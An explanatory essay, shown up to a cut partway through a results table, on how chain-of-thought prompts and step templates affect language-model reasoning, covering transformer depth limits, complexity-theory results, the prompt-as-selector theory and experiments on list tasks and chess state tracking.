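# How prompt templates shape what a chain of thought writes down, and how much prompt design changes reasoning accuracy

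## How a model reasons in text, and where the prompt comes in

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are the chain of thought, and a response without them is a direct answer. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Researchers who compare prompts usually keep the questions the same and vary the prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout around each question. Written steps often raise accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic problems, though the gain varies a great deal with the task and the model. Some requests for steps also work better than others. One theory explains this by selection, meaning that a model computes more than it writes and the prompt determines which part gets written down. Selection might matter because a written word can do something for a model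 that its internal computation cannot.

### From question to answer, one token at a time

Suppose a shelf holds 48 books, readers borrow 19, and a librarian then adds 3 boxes of 12. How many books are on the shelf now? The answer is 65, since 48 − 19 = 29, 3 × 12 = 36, and 29 + 36 = 65.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes in full. A program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "48" might be one token and "librarian" two. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its place in the sequence.

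These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per token, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention adds to each position a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, with larger weights where the vectors match well. The position at the end of the question can therefore collect the 48, the 19, the 3 and the 12. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Any intermediate result that the model works out without writing it down, such as the 29, has to be represented in these vectors.

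After its last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to produce one new token. Software appends that token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model writes a chain of thought by repeating this step many times. To answer the library question directly, the model has to get from the question to "65" without writing anything in between. With a chain of thought, it can first write "48 − 19 = 29" and continue from that result.

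### Why the number of layers matters

A hidden state at one layer depends only on hidden states in the layer below. A calculation that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed. In the library question, the subtraction and the multiplication can happen in parallel, but the addition needs both results. That makes two stages, which is few for a model with dozens of layers, even if a single calculation takes several layers.

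A longer question doesn't always need more sequential steps. Fifty borrowings and deliveries would still only require adding and subtracting a list of numbers, and a shallow network can do much of that in parallel. Parallel computation is harder when order matters. Suppose the librarian repeatedly rearranges five books on a shelf, and the question is which book ends up on the left. The obvious method is to follow the rearrangements one at a time, and no one knows how to compress an arbitrarily long list of them into a fixed number of parallel stages.

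Writing changes this because the model feeds each written token back in at the bottom layer. A result that appears only at the top layer can influence later computation only through the token the model writes. Later positions can also use hidden states from lower layers, but only in the layers above those states, so fewer layers remain to process them. Once the model has written "29", it can use every layer to process that token on the next run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe the effect in terms of serial computations, which must follow one another. Without written steps, the network's depth caps the number of these computations. With T written steps, the cap rises to T, which can grow with the problem even though the depth is fixed.

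They also tested the idea by training transformers on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). The other three were composing permutations (the rearranged-books problem), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. On these, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. These small models learned each task from scratch, so the experiment tests the architecture and is weak evidence of how a general-purpose model responds to a prompt.

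### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they require, makes the limit exact. A transformer that answers without intermediate text can solve only problems in the class TC0, provided its numbers have a realistic precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1), when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. The proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta outline it, replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits. The resulting circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. It needs majority gates because attention averages many numbers.

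How far a model can get beyond TC0 depends on how much it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a model can compute under different limits on the number of steps for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Gain over no steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | – |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory | Little or none |
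| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more | Real, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time | Covers the hardest problems in P, which are out of reach without steps if TC0 ≠ P |

The last column depends on conjectures. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with two inputs each, and it includes the rearranged-books problem. Complexity theorists believe that NC1 and P are both larger than TC0. They also conjecture that TC0 is smaller than the class NL, which would mean that a model that writes no steps can't solve the problem of whether a route connects two points in a directed network. Nobody has proved any of these three conjectures.

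A proof does not look close either. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026), in *Topology inside NC^1*, point out that researchers cannot yet rule out that all of EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, fits into certain families of constant-depth circuits that are weaker than TC0 circuits. These families are non-uniform, meaning that each input length may have its own unrelated circuit. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and a major advance in the field. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

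*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that transformers can solve more problems when given a larger step budget. Raising the budget from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, is enough, as long as r(n) is at least the length of the input. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that computers with more time can solve more problems. A transformer with t steps can imitate a conventional computer running for time t, and a conventional computer can imitate the transformer in time t³ or less. Chaining these imitations together shows that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. Le and colleagues then lowered the exponent from 9 to 1+ε by padding inputs with blank symbols, a standard technique that they had to rework for transformers.

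A model that can write n steps can do at least as much as one that writes none, so the theorem implies that some problem can be solved with slightly more than n written steps but not by answering directly. The theorem doesn't identify a familiar problem of this kind. The claim that a particular task, such as following the books around the shelf, is one of them still depends on the conjectures about TC0.

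### From what is possible to what a model writes

These results concern expressive power, meaning whether some setting of a transformer's weights would solve the problem. In the proofs, researchers set the weights by hand and use an idealised form of attention that is divided equally among the best matches. Real models learn their weights from data, and their gain from a chain of thought may be much smaller. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues (2026) about transformers with a finite alphabet and the standard way of encoding positions. Under that theorem, even with a chain of thought, such transformers can learn to solve only problems within TC0 if the skill must carry over to longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a similar result for an idealised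 learner, which on a problem outside TC0 fails infinitely often to generalise from training lengths to longer test lengths. Neither result rules out gains on inputs of the lengths covered in training, which may be most of what users see.

The positive proofs also depend on what the tokens record. To imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the transformer writes down each of the machine's moves. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it left. A transformer that wrote the same number of tokens about something else would have as many steps of computation but no record of the moves to use. The theorems guarantee that a useful sequence of tokens exists, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular model writes it in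 response to a particular prompt.

### Four ways to prompt

Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in their 2022 paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put questions with worked solutions before the question they wanted answered. The same year, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the phrase "let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without examples. Both methods had forerunners in 2021, including the "scratchpad", on which models wrote down intermediate computations.

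Experiments since then have compared four conditions but have not always distinguished between them. For a direct answer to the library question, the user might add "reply with the number only", and the model has to produce 65 without writing any steps. Generic prompting, as in Kojima's phrase, asks for steps without specifying them, so the model may keep a running count of books, restate the question, or set up an equation.

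With worked examples, the prompt contains other questions and their full solutions, and the model has to infer from these what a step should look like. The examples also show the answer format, the usual length of a solution and the kind of problem to expect, so any of these could explain a gain over answering directly. Li and colleagues mention two studies from 2022 in which examples with incorrect reasoning steps still helped. They think this, together with the success of the bare phrase, suggests that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content. That interpretation fits the depth argument, in which having room to write helps in itself, but it is harder to reconcile with the proofs, which require the tokens to hold the right intermediate results.

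Finally, the user can specify the steps with an instruction such as "after each event, write how many books are on the shelf". The model should then write 29 after the borrowing and 65 after the delivery. A specification of what to write at each step is a step template. The other two kinds of chain of thought also have one, but the model chooses it or guesses it from examples.

The usual labels blur these distinctions. "Zero-shot" and "few-shot" refer only to the number of examples in a prompt, so a zero-shot prompt may contain a vague request for steps or a detailed procedure. Some papers call generic prompting "unsupervised" chain of thought and specified steps "supervised", although neither involves any training. "Unprompted chain of thought" is even less clear, because it can refer to steps written after a generic request that gives no guidance about them, or to steps that appear without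 any request.

Steps of the second kind are now common. Developers often train models on solutions that include intermediate steps, and such a model may well work through the library question when the prompt contains only the question. A control condition with no instruction can therefore produce steps instead of a direct answer. An experiment that treats this condition as direct answering may find that "think step by step" adds little because the model was already writing steps.

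Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before every answer; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. In a typical set-up, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever ways of writing led to correct answers. The model therefore has habits about what to write down before the user specifies anything. Telling it to reply with only a number may shorten the visible reply without removing the chain of thought before it, so a researcher who wants an answer produced without a chain of thought has to switch the reasoning off, where the developer allows it.

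## The theory that a prompt selects what gets written down

Proving that a useful chain of thought exists does not show how to find it. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Supervised Chain of Thought*, compare this to knowing that some Turing machine solves a problem without knowing which one. They trace the difficulty to the step template. They argue that a model's hidden state holds many intermediate results, that each written step records only a few of them, and that the template determines which. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, developed this idea into a general explanation of why some prompts succeed and others fail. They describe a prompt as a selector that extracts task-relevant information from the full hidden state.

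In the library question, the hidden state after the borrowing might represent the 29 books left on the shelf, the number of events so far and the kind of event that just happened. The instruction "after each event, write how many books are on the shelf" selects the 29. An instruction to number the events would select the event count, 1, instead, so the model would have to work out the 29 again when it reached the delivery. "Think step by step" leaves the selection to the model.

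### From hidden state to words and back

The theory starts from a comparison between transformers and recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its hidden state from each item to the next. Each item adds a sequential step, so the depth of the computation grows with the input. A transformer feeds back only the token it has just written.

One token is often too little to continue from. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, illustrate this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a program reports only whether the latest number is greater than 1,000. It reports "no" for both 610 and 987. Adding those numbers gives the next one, 1,597, but nobody could work it out from the two reports.

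A chain of thought solves the problem by using many tokens to describe the state. Zhang and Ding write the cycle as

h_t → (o_1, o_2, …, o_k) → h_{t+1}

where h_t is the hidden state at step t and o_1 to o_k are the tokens of one written step. At the first arrow the model turns its vectors into words, and at the second it turns the words back into vectors. Repeating the cycle T times gives T sequential updates, as in a recurrent network. If each step could be as long as necessary and the conversion lost nothing, the text would carry the whole state forward. Real steps are short, so the authors conclude that each one leaves most of the state behind.

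The formula simplifies what happens inside a step, because the model produces the k tokens in k successive runs. It is safer to read h_t as shorthand for everything the model has computed by the start of the step.

The cycle also needs a vocabulary that can express the state. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan point out that a protein model whose only tokens are the 20 amino acids can't write down its intermediate results, and neither can a chess model whose only tokens are moves. Ordinary language can describe a chessboard, a running total or a list of visited places, so they expect the method to work in language models.

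### Counting the ways to choose

To measure how much choice a template involves, Zhang and colleagues suppose that the hidden state holds n bits of information and that each step extracts up to s of them. A step template is then one way of choosing s bits out of n, and the number of templates is

C(n,s) = n! / (s!(n−s)!)

The table gives the numbers for a 20-bit state. The last column also includes selections of fewer than s bits, which the phrase "up to s" seems to allow but the formula omits.

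| Bits written per step (s) | Ways to choose exactly s of 20 | Ways to choose s or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,351 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 616,666 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

With the authors' formula, the number of templates rises until a step can hold half the state, then falls. At 20 bits the step records everything, so there is only one template and nothing to select. This matches their view that the template matters because steps are short. In the last column, however, longer steps always add templates. Whether longer steps make a good template harder or easier to find therefore depends on a detail of the definition that the theory does not settle.

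The paper predicts that n grows with the number of values in the hidden state and depends on the task, and that s grows with the length of the step, but measures neither. For a rough sense of scale, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers contains 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17. There are about 2 × 10^67 ways to choose 17 bits from 65,536.

No model could search that many templates blindly, and Zhang and Ding say that models use heuristics that greatly reduce the search. In their tests, GPT-4o found the right template without help more than 90% of the time on the easiest group of tasks and 84% of the time on the hardest. The difficulty of finding a template must then depend mainly on how good the heuristics are, and C(n,s) has no term for them.

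Zhang and colleagues say that the formula "estimates" the number of ways to extract information at each step. They derive it from the definition of n and s and don't prove anything about transformers. In *Multi2* (2025), a paper on processing several documents at once, some of the same researchers call the expression a "theoretical bound", but the table shows that the count exceeds it as soon as a step may write fewer than s bits. The count grows much faster if the selection can change between steps. For example, ten steps with 1,140 choices each allow about 4 × 10^30 combinations.

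### Prompt space, answer space and a game of chess

In this theory, solving a problem involves two searches. The first is through the prompt space, the set of step templates that a model could use for the task. Choosing a template amounts to choosing an algorithm, because the template determines what the model keeps track of. In a maze, for example, one algorithm follows a single path to its end before backing up, while another explores all paths one step at a time, and each needs a different record of where it has been. The second search is through the answer space, the set of solutions the model could produce with the chosen template.

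Their main example is a chess task: find a sequence of moves that leads to the end of a game. The answer space S contains every possible sequence of moves, and a subset of it, CR, contains the valid sequences that end the game. Zhang and colleagues roughly measure the difficulty of the search by the ratio

len(CR) / len(S), given the template p

where len stands for the size of a set. A higher ratio means an easier search.

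If the template is "write the current board at each step", the model can read the latest board, choose a valid move and write the resulting board. If the template is "write the number of pieces on the board", the text might run 32, 32, 31, which doesn't show where the pieces are. To find a valid move, the model has to reconstruct the board from the full list of moves, and the paper argues that a transformer isn't deep enough to do this for a long game. The written steps then contribute nothing, and the ratio falls almost to its value for random guessing. The paper predicts the same result for a template that records only whose turn it is.

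A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a model without the board state makes a legal move one time in ten, it will make ten in a row about once in ten billion attempts. With the board state, it might make a legal move 99% of the time, and so make ten in a row in about 90% of attempts.

As written, the ratio doesn't capture this. The rules of chess determine both S and CR, so neither changes with the template, and S is infinite unless someone limits the length of the game. A workable substitute is the probability that a model following template p writes a sequence in CR. This keeps the intended meaning but makes the ratio a success rate that researchers have to measure by experiment, because they can't calculate it from the template alone.

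The division also applies to other prompting methods. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several next steps and pursues the most promising ones. In Graph of Thoughts, it can also merge partial answers and return to them. Zhang and colleagues place both methods in the answer space because they explore more solutions but leave the model to invent its own template. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan had earlier argued that these methods extract more information from the hidden state, a role the later theory assigns to the template. The boundary is blurred because a step that lists four candidate moves also records different information from a step that lists one.

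### What makes the board a good record

The board works as a record because anyone who has it and the next move can work out the next board without looking at anything earlier. The number of pieces doesn't work, because a reader given "31 pieces" and a move from e2 to e4 can't even update the number. The move might have captured a piece.

By the same test, the layout of the pieces is not quite enough. The right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, and the right to capture en passant depends on the previous move. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes a position with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for castling rights, en passant, the side to move and the move counters. The template described as optimal would therefore sometimes omit information needed to determine whether a move is legal.

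The templates in the example also differ in how much information they make the model write down. Each square is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so recording the squares separately takes up to about 237 bits. Recording the number of pieces takes about 5 bits, and recording the side to move takes 1. The formula compares selections of the same size, but here the better template also passes on far more information. An experiment comparing these templates would have to separate the benefit of writing the right things from the benefit of writing more.

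### Whether a model needs the board in writing

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking the nth move takes n computations in a row, because each position depends on the one before. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan wrongly add that this dependency rules out any parallel work. A move is a rule for turning one position into another, and two consecutive rules combine into a single rule. Sixty-four moves can therefore be combined in parallel as 32 pairs, then the 32 results as 16 pairs, and so on until one rule is left after six rounds. The combined rules are enormous tables with an entry for every chess position, but they don't grow with the length of the game.

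In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that tracking a chess board is NC1-complete when each move is written as a starting square and a destination, such as "e2e4". This means the problem is as hard as any in NC1, but circuits of logarithmic depth can solve it. The proof turns the rearranged-books problem into chess, using fixed sequences of moves that permute five pieces. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the board in arbitrarily long games, a limit that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates. Under that assumption, the theory's conclusion holds for long enough games, though the depth required grows far more slowly than claimed.

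The details of the task also matter more than the example suggests. Merrill and colleagues note that tracking may be easier in standard chess notation, which names the piece that moves. Zhang and colleagues say that all the tasks in their experiments require depth that grows in proportion to the input, but some of the simpler ones don't. Deciding whether a count is even or odd (parity), for example, is in TC0. Zhang and Ding assume that the transformer neither memorises results nor reasons at the level of circuits, which would exclude some shortcuts, but real transformers aren't restricted in this way.

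Models trained on chess can reliably make legal moves without a written board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 16-layer transformer on 16 million games to predict the next character of the game record. Its input and output contain only moves, yet 99.8% of its moves were legal. Memorised games can't explain this, because all 100 games he sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. The theory's prediction of near-random moves is clearly false for this model.

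Walker and Lyons tested tracking directly and used the harder notation. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million games to give the exact position after every move, counting an answer as correct only if all 75 labels were right. The largest models, which had six layers, scored between 99.95% and 99.99% on human games and between 96.60% and 99.03% on games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths. The transformers with one and two layers did much worse than the recurrent networks of the same size. On the full-length random games, which were longer, the best model reached only about 80%.

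These results support a limit that depends on depth and length, but the recurrent networks also did poorly on long random games, so the transformer's fixed depth can't be the whole explanation. These were also specialized models trained on millions of games, and a general-purpose language model may be much worse at following a list of moves. If so, a written board would help it more.

### Why a hidden state is not a list of bits

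The theory's count of selections depends on treating the hidden state as a list of separate items from which a prompt can select. In the chess example, the items are not separate, because anyone who knows the layout of the board can count the pieces. An instruction to write both the layout and the number of pieces therefore selects no more information than an instruction to write the layout alone.

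Interventions on chess models suggest that internal representations overlap too. Karvonen found the direction in the hidden state that represented a pawn on a particular square and subtracted it. The model then mostly played as though the pawn were gone. With the subtraction, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without it. But the subtraction also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

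The features a model stores may also differ from the ones a person would name in a prompt. A model trained on the board game Othello records whether each tile belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, according to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). To follow the instruction "write which tiles are black", such a model would have to combine this record with whose turn it is. The theory describes this step as selection, but it involves a small calculation.

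The prompt can also change the hidden state itself. Its tokens come before the written steps, so attention can use them at every layer while the model computes that state. An instruction to keep a running count may lead the model to compute a count it otherwise would not. The n bits then differ from prompt to prompt, so the templates do not all select from the same list. Zhang and colleagues could reply that a trained model computes most of the useful quantities anyway. That may be true for simple counting, but the claim depends on the model and task and would need evidence.

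The theory also doesn't specify which wording selects which bits. Two differently worded instructions might select the same information, and one instruction might select different information on different questions. Even when the information stays the same, the way it is written can matter. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, gave models the current board in several formats. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, did 15% better with plain letters for the pieces than with chess symbols, though both show the same position. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with either. The board was part of the input, so the result concerns reading a state rather than writing one, but it still shows that the choice of information doesn't fully determine how useful a text is to a given model.

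Tokens can also carry information that their ordinary meaning doesn't reveal. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that adds 10 to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back. It would reach the right answers through steps that look wrong to a person. If a language model used a code like this, a template would describe the surface of the text without determining what information the text carried.

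### What reaches the next step besides the text

The theory treats each written step as taking in n bits and passing only s bits to the next step. But attention also gives the next step access to the hidden states at every earlier position. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan include this access in their own equations, which let later positions use the 29 from the library question even if the model never writes it.

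Levy and colleagues instead hold that only tokens last from one run of the model to the next. A key-value cache does store some results for earlier positions, but only to save time, since the model could recompute them from the tokens. This is correct, and it is compatible with the point about attention. The tokens determine all the hidden states at earlier positions, so the cache adds no information beyond the text, although it does contain results that would take many layers of work to recover from the text.

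Both descriptions count against the idea that information disappears when the model doesn't write it down. The model may instead run out of layers to process it. Karvonen found that his 16-layer model didn't represent the board accurately until about layer 12. At later positions in the text, the model could use that representation only from layer 13 onwards, which leaves four layers.

Writing the result down removes this restriction. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan express the route from the top layer back to the bottom as

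h^(m) → o_1, …, o_k → h^(1)

where m is the top layer and 1 is the first. A step template can therefore decide which results get a fresh start at the first layer. That is a narrower role than deciding what survives, and it is the one that the depth theorems support.

### The selector claim without the count

With that change, the theory no longer needs n or s. It becomes the claim that, for tasks that take more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform, the text has to record enough, often enough, for the model to compute each record from the previous one and the question. A record of the board meets this condition almost completely, but a record of the number of pieces doesn't. Levy and colleagues reach a similar requirement by analogy with a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. The person needs to write down enough to carry on, but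 can leave out most of the working.

Evidence also supports the premise that models compute more than they write. When a chain of thought ends in a wrong answer, its hidden states often still contain the information needed for the right one, according to work cited in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Better selection of what gets written down could in principle correct some of those answers.

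The revised claim implies that templates should matter less when a model can track the state by itself. An early experiment fits this. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess moves written as pairs of squares, with or without a letter for the piece that moved. The models then predicted where a given piece would go. With 15,000 training games, the letters raised the share of legal predictions from 74.0% to 87.0%. With 200,000 games, the share rose only from 97.7% to 98.2%. This shows that writing down part of the state can help less as a model learns to work it out, though the experiment didn't test prompting, because the letters were in the training data as well as the input.

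The theory implies that users should identify what information each step must pass to the next and tell the model to write exactly that. Zhang and Ding add that users who aren't reasonably confident about the steps should leave the choice to the model, since a bad template can do worse than none. They tested these ideas on tasks such as counting words and reversing lists, where the information to carry forward is easier to name than in chess, which they considered difficult to implement and evaluate and did not test.

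## Experiments that dictate the steps

The main test of the theory uses nine simple tasks on lists, such as reversing a list or deciding whether it contains an even number of a's. Zhang and colleagues gave these tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at four lengths each and with four prompts. They used 1,000 lists for every combination, which made 144,000 runs in total.

One prompt contains only the task, and another adds "think step by step". The other two specify the steps. Zhang and colleagues consider one set optimal and the other correct but inferior, and they use the inferior set to represent a poor choice by the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each prompt, averaged over the four lengths.

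| Task | List length | Task alone | "Think step by step" | Recommended steps | Inferior steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of a's even? | 20–35 | 56 | 77 | 88 | 51 |
| Even pairs: how often does the letter change? | 10–25 | 35 | 49 | 78 | 44 |
| Cycle navigation: where do moves around a ring of five places end? | 30–60 | 42 | 44 | 59 | 23 |
| Reversal | 10–25 | 21 | 25 | 43 | 14 |
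| Equal number: do the 0s ever fall behind the 1s? | 20–50 | 78 | 89 | 92 | 84 |
| Palindrome: does the second half mirror the first? | 25–55 | 87 | 87 | 96 | 67 |
| Odds first: move every other letter to the front | 8–15 | 14 | 12 | 44 | 2 |
| Sorting | 8–15 | 21 | 14 | 26 | 17 |
| Duplication: write the list twice | 40–70 | 63 | 69 | 71 | 64 |
| All nine | | 46 | 52 | 66 | 41 |

The recommended steps beat generic prompting in all 36 combinations of task and length, by 14.4 percentage points on average and by 0.3 to 42.1 points individually. Generic prompting is only 5.5 points better on average than the task alone, and it is worse in ten combinations.

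### Parity, letter by letter

In the parity task, the model has to decide whether a given letter appears an even number of times in a list. Suppose the letter is a and the list is a, b, b, a, a, b, a. The recommended prompt tells the model to start a count at 0, add 1 for every match, and write down the count after each letter. It should write 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and conclude that the number is even. The inferior prompt tells it to write yes or no for each letter, depending on whether the letter matches. It should write yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, yes, but it then has to decide whether the number of yeses is even, which is the original problem with different symbols.

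On lists of 20 letters, GPT-4o mini got 57.9% right when given only the task, 88.1% with "think step by step" and 95.3% with the running count. With yes or no, it got 49.9%, no better than chance.

This is the paper's clearest evidence that the content of the steps matters. Both sets of steps have one entry per letter, so the number of steps can't explain the 45-point gap. The result also fits the narrower version of the theory, in which each record has to contain enough for the model to compute the next one. A running count is enough, but a yes or no contains nothing about the earlier letters.

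The result shows only that GPT-4o mini hasn't learned to count the yeses reliably without a running count. Other transformers may not need one, since parity is in TC0. The model can also make mistakes in writing the running count. Accuracy with it fell to 78.1% at 35 letters. If a single mistake always made the answer wrong, the error rate would be about 0.7% per letter, up from 0.2% at 20 letters.

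Cycle navigation shows a similar pattern. The model starts at place 0 on a ring of five and follows moves that mean stay, forward or back. With the inferior steps, it converts these moves to 0, 1 and −1 and then adds them all at once. With 30 moves, the model got 26.6% of answers right this way, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. It got 84.7% right when it updated its position after every move.

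In the even-pairs task, the inferior steps have the model label each pair of neighbouring letters True or False and count the Trues only at the end. These steps scored higher than generic prompting with ten letters (78.9% against 70.7%) but lower with 25 (18.3% against 26.6%). GPT-4o mini may be able to count a few Trues without writing anything down. If so, a template that leaves some work for the end would reduce accuracy only on long lists.

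### How large the gain is

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that the best prompts improve performance by over 50%, but they don't state the baseline. The recommended steps never beat generic prompting by 50 percentage points. They beat giving the task alone by that much only once, on even pairs at 15 letters, where accuracy rises from 38.1% to 88.2%. In relative terms, they improve on generic prompting by more than 50% in 15 of the 36 combinations, often from a low starting point. For reversal at 25 letters, for example, they more than triple accuracy, from 7.4% to 26.1%, but the model still fails about three times in four.

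The gain also depends heavily on the task. On odds first with ten letters, accuracy was 22.0% for the task alone, 14.4% with generic prompting, 56.5% with the recommended steps and 1.8% with the inferior ones. On sorting, generic prompting did worse at every length than both the task alone and the inferior steps. On duplication, the steps hardly mattered. The recommended procedure is to copy the string and append the copy, which leaves no intermediate result to record. It beat generic prompting by 0.6 to 2.8 points, differences that can easily arise by chance in samples of 1,000 lists.

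These results help assess the advice to leave the steps to the model when in doubt. Compared with generic prompting, the inferior steps lost 11.3 points on average and the recommended ones gained 14.4. A user choosing between these two sets would therefore gain on average if the chance of picking the recommended one were above 44%. That threshold is low, but it depends on how bad the inferior steps are, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs to show the effect of a poor template.

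### What else the prompts changed

The largest gains come from the odds first task, where the prompts also differ in how well they explain the task. The prompt with the task alone and the generic prompt never define "odds first" and give only one example, in which a, b, c, d becomes b, d, a, c. This makes sense only if the first letter has index 0, as in most programming languages, so that b and d have the odd indices. The recommended steps tell the model to move letters whose "index is odd", while the inferior steps refer to odd positions, which people usually count from one. Counting from one would give a, c, b, d, which contradicts the example. Some of the gap between the prompts may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the task. Without odds first, the average gain over generic prompting falls from 14.4 to 12.2 points.

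Zhang and colleagues describe their inferior steps as technically correct, but the ones for the reversal task don't reverse a list. They instruct the model to move the leftmost letter to the right-hand end, once for every letter in the list, which restores the original order. For example, abcd becomes bcda, then cdab, then dabc, and finally abcd again. The model could succeed only by departing from the instructions. In one example from the paper, it carried out all 15 moves, then wrote a correctly reversed list that the moves couldn't have produced, and lost a letter when joining the list into a string. The low scores on this task show that a wrong algorithm lowers accuracy, which is a weaker finding than showing that a correct algorithm lowers accuracy when the model writes down the wrong information.

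The baseline is also uncertain because the task-only prompt doesn't forbid intermediate steps. The first column of results is therefore not a reliable measure of direct answering, and comparisons with it may understate what generic prompting adds.

On most tasks, the recommended prompt supplies an algorithm and also specifies what to write down, so either could explain an improvement. Sorting separates the two better than the other tasks because all four prompts name the same algorithm, insertion sort. The recommended prompt also tells the model to move letters one at a time into a new list and display the list each time. It beats generic prompting by 9.3 to 15.2 points, so details of the procedure seem to help even when the prompt already names the algorithm. Experiments with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld test more directly how much a model gains from being given an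 algorithm.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues wrote the "optimal" steps by hand instead of searching for them, and wrote one inferior alternative per task. Comparing two templates can show that the choice matters, but not that either is the best available or that the number of alternatives is close to C(n,s). To test the theory's predictions, researchers would need many templates for each task and a way to rank them before seeing the scores.

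### GPT-4o, and searching for answers instead

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Ding gave the full-size GPT-4o ten tasks with 50 problems each. Their prompt for direct answers prohibited intermediate steps. GPT-4o averaged 13% accuracy when answering directly, 74% with generic prompting, 90% with steps the researchers considered correct, and 20% with steps they considered incorrect. The biggest gains over generic prompting were on sorting, from 36% to 90%, and multiplication, from 14% to 44%.

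With 50 problems, each answer is worth two percentage points, so the improvement on parity from 94% to 100% is a difference of three lists. The 2025 paper reprints the 2024 paper's results for six of the tasks with one unexplained change. The score for direct answers on reversal is 48% instead of 0%.

Better template selection may explain only part of the gain. On the four hardest tasks (odds first, addition, multiplication and sorting), GPT-4o found the right template by itself 84% of the time, so correcting the template in the remaining runs could add at most 16 points. But specifying the steps raised the average on these tasks by 25 points, from 53.5% to 78.5%. If the 84% describes the same runs, at least nine of those points must have another source.

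One possibility is that explicit instructions make a model carry out a familiar procedure more carefully. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in counting experiments, generic prompting led to more mistakes even when the model had chosen to keep a counter. The model often skipped steps, whereas a model given specified steps updated the counter at each one. Such an instruction changes how consistently the model records a quantity without changing which quantity it selects.

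Zhang and Ding also tried Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts, which leave the template to the model. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Task | Generic prompting | Tree | Graph | Specified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle navigation | 78 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Stack manipulation | 92 | 36 | 72 | 96 |
| Addition | 84 | 94 | 92 | 88 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 18 | 20 | 44 |
| Sorting | 36 | 66 | 80 | 90 |
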